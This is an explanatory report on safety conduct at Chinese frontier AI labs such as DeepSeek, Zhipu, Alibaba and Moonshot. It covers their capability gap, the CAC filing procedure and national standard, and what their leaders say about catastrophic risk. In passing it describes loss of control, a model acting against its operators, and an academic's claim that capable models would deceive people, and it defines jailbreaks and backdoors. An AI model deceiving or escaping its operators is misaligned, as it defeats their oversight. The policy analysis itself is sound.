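# Safety Conduct at Chinese Frontier AI Labs: State Regulation and Leaders' Beliefs

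## Which companies and rules are at issue

China's frontier AI labs are the Chinese companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Alibaba and Moonshot are among the most prominent. They sell chatbots and programming tools, and have published the trained parameters, or weights, of many of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify these open-weight models. Like their American rivals, these companies work on systems that could pose two kinds of catastrophic risk. One is misuse, in which a model's knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking helps someone cause mass harm. The other is loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it.

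Some heads of American labs often warn of catastrophe in public. The heads of the Chinese labs do so less often, but their companies are bound by state rules for AI services. Whether those rules have the effect on safety that a leader's conviction is supposed to have depends on what the companies are like, what the rules cover, and what would count as the same effect.

### The four companies

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. He held 67.4% of the company after a late 2026 fundraising that valued it at US$86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). When DeepSeek first took outside money, in June 2026, most investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages and received no votes. Only China's state-backed AI fund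 invested directly and kept its voting rights, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reported. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* names the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the newer shareholders. DeepSeek's best-known models, R1 of January 2025 and V4 of April 2026, have open weights, and Liang has told investors that he plans to continue with open models. Of the four companies, DeepSeek is the one where a single person's beliefs are most likely to shape conduct.

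Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University with money from Alibaba, Tencent and state entities, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026 (AktienCheck, *Z.AI Aktie*, 2026). The company, now legally named Z.AI Co., Ltd., lists nine directors, three of them independent, in a stock exchange filing (*于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果*, 2026). Zhipu published GLM-4.5 with open weights in 2025. It launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026 through its own subscription and chat services and plans to publish the weights after completing safety measures, according to Mynavi News (*「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か*, 2026).

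Alibaba is a large listed group whose cloud subsidiary develops the Qwen models. It has used open weights to attract customers to its paid cloud services. Meinhardt and colleagues report that by September 2025 Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported on 16 November that Alibaba was keeping the new flagship's weights closed, unlike those of earlier flagships. Within three weeks the company had published the weights of a much smaller related model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

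Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua professor who had worked at Google and Meta, co-founded it in early 2023. Its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and open weights (The Straits Times, *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, 2026). Its investors include Tencent, Meituan and China Mobile (The Straits Times, *China’s Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows*, 2026). To prepare for a Hong Kong listing, Moonshot is dissolving a Cayman Islands holding company and moving its investors into the main Chinese company. Beijing has been pressing firms to do this before they list, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting and names Alibaba as another investor.

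Alibaba has therefore invested in two of its three rivals here, and Tencent in all three. Shared shareholders, as well as shared rules, could partly explain similar conduct at the four companies.

Three other Chinese developers also appear in the evidence. MiniMax, like Zhipu, is a start-up listed in Hong Kong. 01.AI is a smaller start-up from the same generation. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.

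### How far behind the American models they are

At the end of November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, a score that the firm Artificial Analysis computes from many benchmarks. It scored 47 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which explains part of the gap. The article also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months.

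Government testers arrived at similar figures earlier in the year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that Artificial Analysis's data showed a fairly steady gap. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, though NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented this as a general figure.

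Bloomberg Intelligence reached a very different result in October, putting the gap at only 3% because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. This is one benchmark, and a difference of a few points between leading models can't be converted into months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, and that the impression that they are about to overtake American ones comes from other factors, such as China's electricity supply or its pool of engineers. A lag of six to eight months in general capability seems the most defensible estimate. The lag may grow, because American chip restrictions and measures against copying from American models could delay Zhipu's next flagship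 to early 2027 or later and Moonshot's to the middle of that year, according to a Reuters report relayed in etnet's *路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026).

The lag in capability complicates any comparison of conduct. A Chinese lab may have weaker safeguards than an American one because its leaders care less about safety, or because its models have not yet reached the capabilities that made the American lab tighten its own. Comparing labs at the same level of capability, instead of on the same date, partly solves this problem, but a lab can still be faulted if it never checks what level its models have reached.

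### Who makes the rules, and how far they bind

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services for the public. It oversees TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes many of the technical standards for AI, and CNCERT-CC, the country's computer emergency response centre. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the two bodies jointly released the country's main guidance on AI risk under the CAC's direction.

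A second set of institutions has formed around the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, tests models and helps organise the voluntary pledge that companies first signed in December 2024 through China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT and the AIIA have no power comparable to the CAC's ability to keep a service from the Chinese public, so their influence depends largely on companies' willingness to take part.

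These bodies issue texts that differ greatly in legal force, but English-language accounts often group them together as "Chinese AI regulation". The table ranks the texts from most to least binding.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Cybersecurity Law | Binding; the instruments below must conform to it |
| Regulation | The CAC, often with other ministries | Rules for generative AI services | Binding on the providers it covers, with penalties |
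| Standard | National standards bodies, often from TC260 drafts | Labelling of AI-generated content | Binding if mandatory; a recommended standard gains force when the CAC applies it in approving services |
| Guidance | TC260 and CNCERT-CC | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | No legal force |
| Pledge | Companies, through the AIIA | Chinese industry pledge | Depends on the signatories' good faith and reputation |

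Standards affect approval through filing, the procedure by which the CAC assesses and registers a generative AI service before the company offers it to the public. A company that ignores a recommended standard may fail to get its service approved even if it has broken no law.

Guidance can also become binding. TC260 released the first version of its risk framework in September 2024 and a draft plan for the corresponding standards four months later. Sheehan and Singer report that some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. They expect Chinese authorities to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than American authorities do. Guidance is therefore some evidence of what future rules will require, though a company can disregard a particular passage without legal consequences until a regulator acts on it.

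Companies also help draft the rules. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgments of the second framework, and ten of the seventeen signatories of the industry pledge contributed to a 2025 standard for generative AI, according to Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project. This makes it harder to treat the rules as purely external, because a company that helps write a standard can include its existing practices, and its later compliance then shows little about what the standard changed.

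American labs also have rules to follow. Caixin Global contrasts China's mandatory filing with the US federal policy of voluntary cooperation, but notes that California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company document that names severe risks, sets capability thresholds and says what the company will do when a model reaches them. American labs, like Chinese ones, may therefore be taking some safety measures to comply with the law even when they appear to be acting from conviction.

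### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and in official texts it also covers political security and content control. The 2025 standard lists 31 main *anquan* risks for developers to guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Colville found that sample test questions accompanying the standard treated Taiwan's democratisation as an example of undermining national unity. When he asked a Zhipu model about Taiwan's democratisation, it answered that no such process existed, which counts as safe behaviour under the standard.

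The other meaning is close to what Western researchers mean by AI safety. In the second framework, the drafters discuss people losing control of advanced AI systems and propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, as Sheehan and Singer describe. A company could pass every political test in the standard without building any such controls.

Singer took the December 2024 pledge, whose English version promises "AI safety and security", as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agree on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville objects that in China the phrase puts political security first. Because the wording allows both readings, the tests a company runs are better evidence of which risks it has in mind.

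### What would count as substitution

Safety conduct means what a lab observably does about risk, as distinct from what it says. An outsider can check:

- whether the lab tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and whether anyone independent repeats the tests;
- which safeguards the model has, and how well they hold when someone attacks them;
- what the lab publishes about tests, failures and incidents;
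- whether it releases a model's weights at once, after a delay for further risk assessment, or never;
- whether anyone inside the company has the authority to stop a release, and on what grounds.

Speeches and signatures do not count as conduct, though they create promises that can later be compared with it. Announcements about a model are a borderline case. Stan reported that Alibaba said it had removed data aimed at boosting attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The announcement is on record, but testers would have to establish whether the model refuses requests for help in these areas. A lab may also test a good deal and publish nothing, so a lack of published results leaves its conduct unknown.

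Regulation substitutes for a leader's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that their own company must act to prevent it, if two conditions hold. First, a company whose leader lacks this belief behaves under the rules as a leader who held it would choose to behave voluntarily. Second, the rules make the company do more than it would have done without them. The second condition is needed because a lab might have other reasons to act the same way, such as testing its models to please foreign customers or keeping weights closed to protect revenue.

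Suppose a regulator required every lab to test its models for help with biological weapons before release. Regulation would substitute for belief if it made a lab with an indifferent leader test as thoroughly, and withhold a dangerous model as readily, as a lab with a worried leader would have done voluntarily. But the indifferent leader might order only the minimum test that satisfies the regulator, while the worried leader uses the requirement to get time and staff for a serious one. Regulation would then complement belief, achieving more where the leader is already convinced of the risk, and a country that relied on regulation alone would get only the minimum test.

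Regulation and leaders' beliefs may also concern different risks. A lab could conscientiously test its chatbot on thousands of politically sensitive questions without ever asking it about viruses. The lab would look closely supervised by a count of rules or tests, but its conduct on biological weapons would still depend on its leaders' beliefs.

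## What the heads of Chinese labs say about AI risk

The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba seldom voice fear of an AI catastrophe, but Zhipu's leaders have done so. Zhipu's chief executive signed a call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No head of a leading American lab had signed it by November 2025. These leaders and their staff have spoken mostly about superintelligence and jobs, so their statements bear on loss of control but hardly at all on AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks.

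### Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek

Before 2025, Liang had given only two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In the second, in July 2024, he said DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people: "Our destination is AGI" (quoted in The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits*, 2025).

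Liang spoke at much greater length to investors on 20 May 2026 (OODA Loop, *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*). The gist, that AGI research would come before commercialisation, was public within two days (TMTPost, *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits*, 2026). A transcript of the four-hour meeting leaked in July, and the state-owned outlet Yicai reported on it (The Standard, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*). Liang has not confirmed the recording, according to the disclaimer in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, checked 118 remarks from Tencent Tech's version and found several apparent transcription errors, including one where Liang seems to defend keeping models closed. His general argument is well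 attested, but quotations from the transcript may not be his exact words.

Liang sees a weakness in today's models, which do not keep learning on the job as a new employee does. If a model could, he said, it could study a company for two months and then replace anyone. It could also develop its own successor, which would then develop a better one. Liang calls this a singularity but expects it to come gradually. He expects robots that do household chores and care for the elderly only after that. In the question session he said that progress may become non-linear once AI speeds up AI research, and that he sees no ceiling to the scaling of language models. At DeepSeek, AI still does research only together with people, but the first purpose of each new model is to help the company build the next one.

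Liang presented self-improvement to his investors simply as the fastest route to AGI. OpenAI, by contrast, said in November 2025 that safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow development as AI capable of improving itself comes closer. It also called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, includes the statement in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), a collection of evidence on AI companies' safety practices.

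The dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. None of the thirteen investors' questions that The Low Down translated concerned safety either. Liang talked a good deal about "restraint", by which he meant taking on few projects and not fighting for market share. He also said the founders had started with enormous goodwill toward the world and believed AI would be useful to humanity.

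Liang was raising 50 billion yuan, so he had an obvious reason not to dwell on the dangers of what he is building. But he was not especially guarded that day. According to ChinaTalk, he remarked that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which is riskier to tell investors than that AI might be dangerous. His not mentioning catastrophe therefore suggests that it is not prominent in his thinking about the company's plans, though it can't show that he has considered the risk and dismissed it.

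Some of his staff have been gloomier. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed technology conference in autumn 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its overall effect on society. He said AI would eventually free people from work altogether and that this would profoundly disrupt society. The company's head of AI governance had talked about ethical guardrails at an open-source conference in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute took the two appearances as signs that DeepSeek's researchers and policy staff were engaging more with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That reads too much into them, because mass unemployment, though a grave social harm, is a different risk from misuse or loss of control.

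### Zhang Peng and Tang Jie at Zhipu

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has been sceptical about timelines for superintelligence. When the company released GLM-4.6 on 30 September 2025, he said it might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. He also considered the concept too vague for a specific date, according to Business Day's *China AI start-up downplays artificial superintelligence* (2025). The Standard's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* reported the same remarks in Hong Kong.

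In October, Zhang signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Nation's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports that the statement had more than 800 signatories when it was released on 22 October, and that they warned of mass unemployment, lost freedom and the erosion of human control. The Future of Life Institute checked eight companies for signatures and found six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind, none of them from the leadership, and nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhang was the only chief executive it found. The evidence for his signature is the institute's own list, but the institute organised the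 statement, and Zhipu could have corrected a mistake when it answered the institute's company surveys for both later editions of the index.

Zhang's scepticism is fairly easy to reconcile with his signature. Someone who expects full superintelligence to be far off gives up little by supporting a ban on it, and the statement does not oblige Zhipu to stop training its current kind of model. But Zhang was also about three months from taking his company public, and opposing the industry's most ambitious goal was unlikely to attract investors. His signature is therefore better evidence of concern than a general remark about responsible AI would have been.

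Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Zhang have both acknowledged that the field must prepare for existential risks and align superintelligent systems, meaning make them pursue what people intend. The Future of Life Institute paraphrases these statements without quoting them. In December 2025 it wrote that the leaders of Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "spoken more explicitly about existential risks", but that this had not yet led to quantitative safety plans or credible ways of monitoring and controlling advanced systems at any of the four companies.

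Zhipu is the clearest counter-example to the view that the leaders of Chinese labs are silent about AI risk, though there is much less evidence for Zhipu than for Anthropic. The evidence consists of one signature and some paraphrased acknowledgements, and the company's official communications do not discuss extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, repeats this evidence and adds no newer statement by Zhang or Tang.

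### Alibaba and Moonshot

There is even less evidence about the views of Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive. In both editions of the index, the institute says only that Alibaba Cloud's leaders and corporate communications rarely engage with extreme risk in public, which leaves open what Wu thinks. Alibaba evidently does some work on such risk, though. It announced that it had trained Qwen4-Max against misuse, and in the July edition the institute's reviewers found the company more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

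The index's nine companies do not include Moonshot, so the institute has no finding on its founder, Yang Zhilin. Counting him among the silent leaders would be a guess based on the general reputation of Chinese founders.

### Western leaders disagree with one another

Dario Amodei of Anthropic best fits the usual picture of a Western lab leader worried about AI. He told the US Congress in 2023 that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years, and he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI also signed it, and in 2023 he urged senators to license AI developers. Two years later, however, he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and wrote that living through the singularity would feel "impressive but manageable". The Future of Life Institute lists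 all of these statements. Altman may have changed his mind, or American politics may have changed what it was useful for him to say, so even a large number of public statements is uncertain evidence of what a leader believes.

No Chinese lab leader in either edition of the index is on record as being as dismissive of AI risk as Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, or Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. In February 2026 Mensch called warnings about extreme AI risks "distraction tactics" and said that the greatest near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He believes that large companies exaggerate existential risk to obtain rules that would shut out smaller competitors. The Future of Life Institute records that he has also called the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious endeavor". LeCun called fears of an existential threat "complete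 B.S." Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has stressed the benefits of self-improving AI much as Liang did.

Elon Musk has warned about AI since 2014, and in 2026 he told the jury in his lawsuit against Altman that it "could kill us all". Yet the institute's 2026 reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company, xAI. They concluded that what leaders say is an unreliable guide to what their companies do, naming Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as xAI. So a Chinese leader's silence about AI risk isn't reliable evidence that their lab neglects safety.

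### Silence is weak evidence of disbelief

Chinese founders may keep quiet about catastrophe for reasons unrelated to how likely they think it is, such as political caution. Beijing told DeepSeek in early 2025 not to engage with the media without approval, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Future of Life Institute. Liang's leaked remarks then showed that unplanned publicity can disrupt a company's plans. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its second fundraising round days after comments attributed to him about US-Chinese competition went viral. ChinaTalk adds that he was reportedly furious about the leak and again postponed plans for a stock-market listing. DeepSeek raised money later in the year, so the leak only delayed its fundraising.

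The remarks that caused this trouble were about rivalry with America. Catastrophic risk is a much safer subject in China than that episode might suggest. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects warnings by Chinese officials and academics. The computer scientist Andrew Yao called for attention to "existential risks" in 2025 and said that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Xi Jinping himself has warned of loss of control. None of the people MIRI quotes runs an AI company, and a founder may have less freedom than a senior academic. But Zhang signed his statement, and Chen gave his gloomy forecast at a state-backed event. Political caution therefore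 better explains why founders avoid unapproved publicity than why they avoid this topic.

A second reason they say little about AI risk is that they are occupied with models and products. Chinese AI founders tend to avoid the media and concentrate on building models, according to OODA Loop. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview from October 2025, Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, described a community more interested in practical applications than in AGI timelines or self-improving AI. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* summarises a conversation in which Zhang and the founder of an investor platform discussed the evolution of AI, the limits of its applications and Zhipu's business model. Someone who is asked mainly about products will say little about extinction. This explanation fits Zhipu and Alibaba better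 than DeepSeek. Liang told his investors that AGI mattered more than profit and spent much of the meeting on AI that develops its own successors, so commercial concerns can't explain his silence.

The Western habit of discussing catastrophe also reflects how the AI safety field developed. Much of the American field began in nonprofits, where a few people with an unpopular idea could find a wealthy patron and pursue it for years. China has no such sector. Comparable research takes place in universities, among people with ordinary academic careers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, podcast host Nathan Labenz's report on two weeks there in July 2026. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their p(doom), their personal estimates of the probability that AI ends in disaster, over lunch. The professor said no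 and asked whether Americans really did that. He said his colleagues didn't read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about runaway AI development, because it was "too political". Labenz names none of the people he met, so readers can't check how typical this professor is. But the exchange shows that someone can work on AI safety for years without using the terms Western observers listen for.

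People can also be both worried and optimistic about AI. Tse cited a post-ChatGPT survey in which Chinese respondents thought AGI could pose an existential risk but still wanted it developed because they considered the risk largely controllable. He warned that such surveys have limited samples. A founder who shared this view would have little reason to warn the public but would still have reason to fund safety research.

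Lab leaders may regard catastrophic risk as the state's responsibility, which is the explanation that matters most for regulation. Some Chinese companies had promised to publish their own safety frameworks but had not done so. Labenz's best guess was that both sides accept a division of labour in which the government sets standards and a company would be overstepping if it published its own. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed a similar attitude to Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and criticised their complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk.

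A leader could firmly believe that AI might cause a catastrophe but trust the state to deal with the danger, and so not think that his own company must act to prevent it. He would follow the existing rules and do nothing about risks they didn't cover, much like a leader who did not believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

### The objection to a Western lens

In early February 2026, industry insiders responded to Western criticism by saying that Chinese firms were mitigating AI risks in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them from a Western perspective, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They stressed that safety depends on cultural context.

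The objection has some force against assessments based on public statements. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators measures how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders speak about catastrophic outcomes. A company in a country where founders avoid the press and the government may have to approve interviews will score badly on it, whatever the company does internally.

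The objection is much weaker against tests of the models. Instructions for spreading a pathogen work equally well in any culture, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) works no matter who hosts the model. Chinese researchers have also set their own standard. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, proposed that capability and safety should rise together along a 45-degree line. Labenz found that Chinese models were visibly below that line, and he reports that people in Chinese AI do not much dispute this.

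### How an outsider could infer what a leader believes

Lab heads' private beliefs have to be inferred mostly from voluntary choices that require them to give something up, most obviously how they allocate money and staff. According to The Low Down, Liang told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that hallucination, a model's habit of inventing facts, was fixable but not a priority. ChinaTalk concluded from the leaked minutes that the vast majority of the company's resources go into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence. These accounts suggest what DeepSeek prioritises, but it could have a safety team that Liang did not mention to investors.

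Such choices are more revealing at DeepSeek than at the other companies because Liang, as majority owner, could pay for safety research without asking other shareholders. But even he may not decide alone. In the remarks Wu reproduces, Liang told the investors that he pushes a decision through only when there is consensus, and that the company's vision exists in how people work and has never been written down. Outsiders therefore can't look up whether that vision includes any limit on dangerous research.

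What leaders say in private would also help, but it is hard to interpret. Even in the leaked meeting, Liang had an audience to win over. Stock-exchange filings are not much better. Lawyers draft the risk sections of a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning about AI there would be weak evidence of the chief executive's own fears.

Regulation makes it even harder to infer leaders' beliefs from their companies' conduct, because ordering a test that the CAC requires is no evidence of what a leader believes. A company's actions are informative only if they go beyond the requirements and pressure from customers, investors or competitors does not explain them. Zhipu's planned delay in releasing the GLM-5.4 weights would be good evidence of Zhang's convictions if no official had asked for it and Zhipu lost users because of it.

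## How an AI service gets approval in China, and what the rules have changed

The main rules for AI services in China are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the Measures in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. In practice, a company can't offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until the CAC has accepted its filing. The tests behind that decision mostly concern political content, discrimination and other people's rights, and address catastrophic risk only indirectly.

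### Who has to file

Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must file, according to AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Officials read this phrase broadly. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in spring 2024. The lawyers understood the phrase to cover all the usual public chatbots and image generators, including those sold through a programming interface (API), and possibly some products meant only for businesses.

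Such a service has to go through two procedures. China introduced the first, algorithm filing, in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. Companies could complete it up to ten working days after launch, and the lawyers called it largely a formality. The newer procedure applies only to generative AI, and officials test the model themselves. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe this "dual filing" as still in force.

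An app that only calls another company's filed model has an easier route. Its operator registers the app with the local CAC office and does not submit a safety assessment. Regulators therefore mainly scrutinize the companies that supply the models.

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot have all filed services, according to the market-entry firm AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. Western companies that want Chinese users face the same procedure. Apple Intelligence was among seven newly filed on-device services in July 2026, and a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) indicates that Apple extended the filing to tablets and laptops in November.

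### From application to launch

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer it as a text chatbot in Chinese and English. It begins with the algorithm filing, for which it submits a signed undertaking, an account of how it handles algorithm security, a self-assessment and a summary for publication. The main filing then has six steps, according to the city's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

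1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses the model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and run their own security tests. They either tell the company what to change before it resubmits or send the application to Beijing.
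6. National officials review the documents and the technology again. They either issue a filing number or make the company start a new filing.

Besides the safety assessment, the company must submit its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It must also supply test accounts with and without its additional moderation. Officials can then see whether the model itself gives acceptable answers or relies on a filter to catch the bad ones.

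In 2024 the process was less orderly than the guide suggests. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models or only forwarded documents, and some said the CAC had outsourced the testing. A company might have to retrain its model several times before officials were satisfied. One lawyer said a company could not really fail, because it could always adjust the model and try again, though some could spend a long time doing this.

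Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Sheehan's reading fits the Guangzhou procedure for a company with its own model much better than Zhang's, which is closer to the route for apps that call a filed model.

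The number of approvals has grown quickly. In August 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted 190 filed models. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest count, in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions as of 31 October 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures are not counts of models or companies.

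The CAC publishes only successful filings, so these figures can't be used to calculate a rejection rate. The news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had been filed, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have applied. The growth in filings suggests that officials have less time for each service. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling with the volume in 2024 and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised to streamline filing and reduce its cost to companies.

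### What the national standard requires

The technical basis for the company's own assessment is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025 and translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is meant to support filing, registration and testing, mainly of the public-facing services that must file under the Measures. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud subsidiary, MiniMax and 01.AI helped draft it, but Zhipu and Moonshot did not.

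One appendix sorts 31 risks into five groups, and another sets minimum numbers of blocked keywords and test questions for each risk. Both are "for reference", so a company could in principle justify a different method, but the main text requires at least 90% of the model's answers to pass.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 200 | 50 |
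| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy | No minimum | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | No minimum | 20 |

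The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries and a weekly update. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500 keywords, 1,600 of them for the group headed by socialist values, so the company chooses how to allocate most of the list. The main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions and a monthly update. The minimums for these add up to 1,130, so the company chooses how to allocate at least 870 questions.

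The company also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The second bank is meant to catch models that avoid unsafe answers by refusing to discuss China at all.

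Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the company samples the content. If more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company must not use the source. After collection, the company samples the data again and applies the same limit. It then filters all remaining data before training, using a method such as a keyword search or a classification model.

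The company must also train and test the people who label its data, and the person who labels an item can't also review it. A reviewer must approve every item of safety data. The company must regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. It must also keep the computers used for training separate from those that serve users, either physically or by software.

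In its introduction, CSET questions how well officials can enforce the stricter requirements when competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly. The numerical tests are easier to enforce than the rules on staff and internal records because officials can repeat the tests using the test accounts.

### A worked example

The Guangzhou start-up now runs the standard's checks. It samples 2,000 posts from each of two web forums. In one, 84 posts (4.2%) contain illegal or unhealthy content, so the start-up may use that forum. In the other, 130 posts (6.5%) do, so it must leave that forum out. The table compares its remaining results, which are all invented, with the standard's thresholds.

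| Check | Minimum sample | Required result | Start-up's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 3,868 of 4,000 (96.7%) | Pass |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | 98.4% | Pass |
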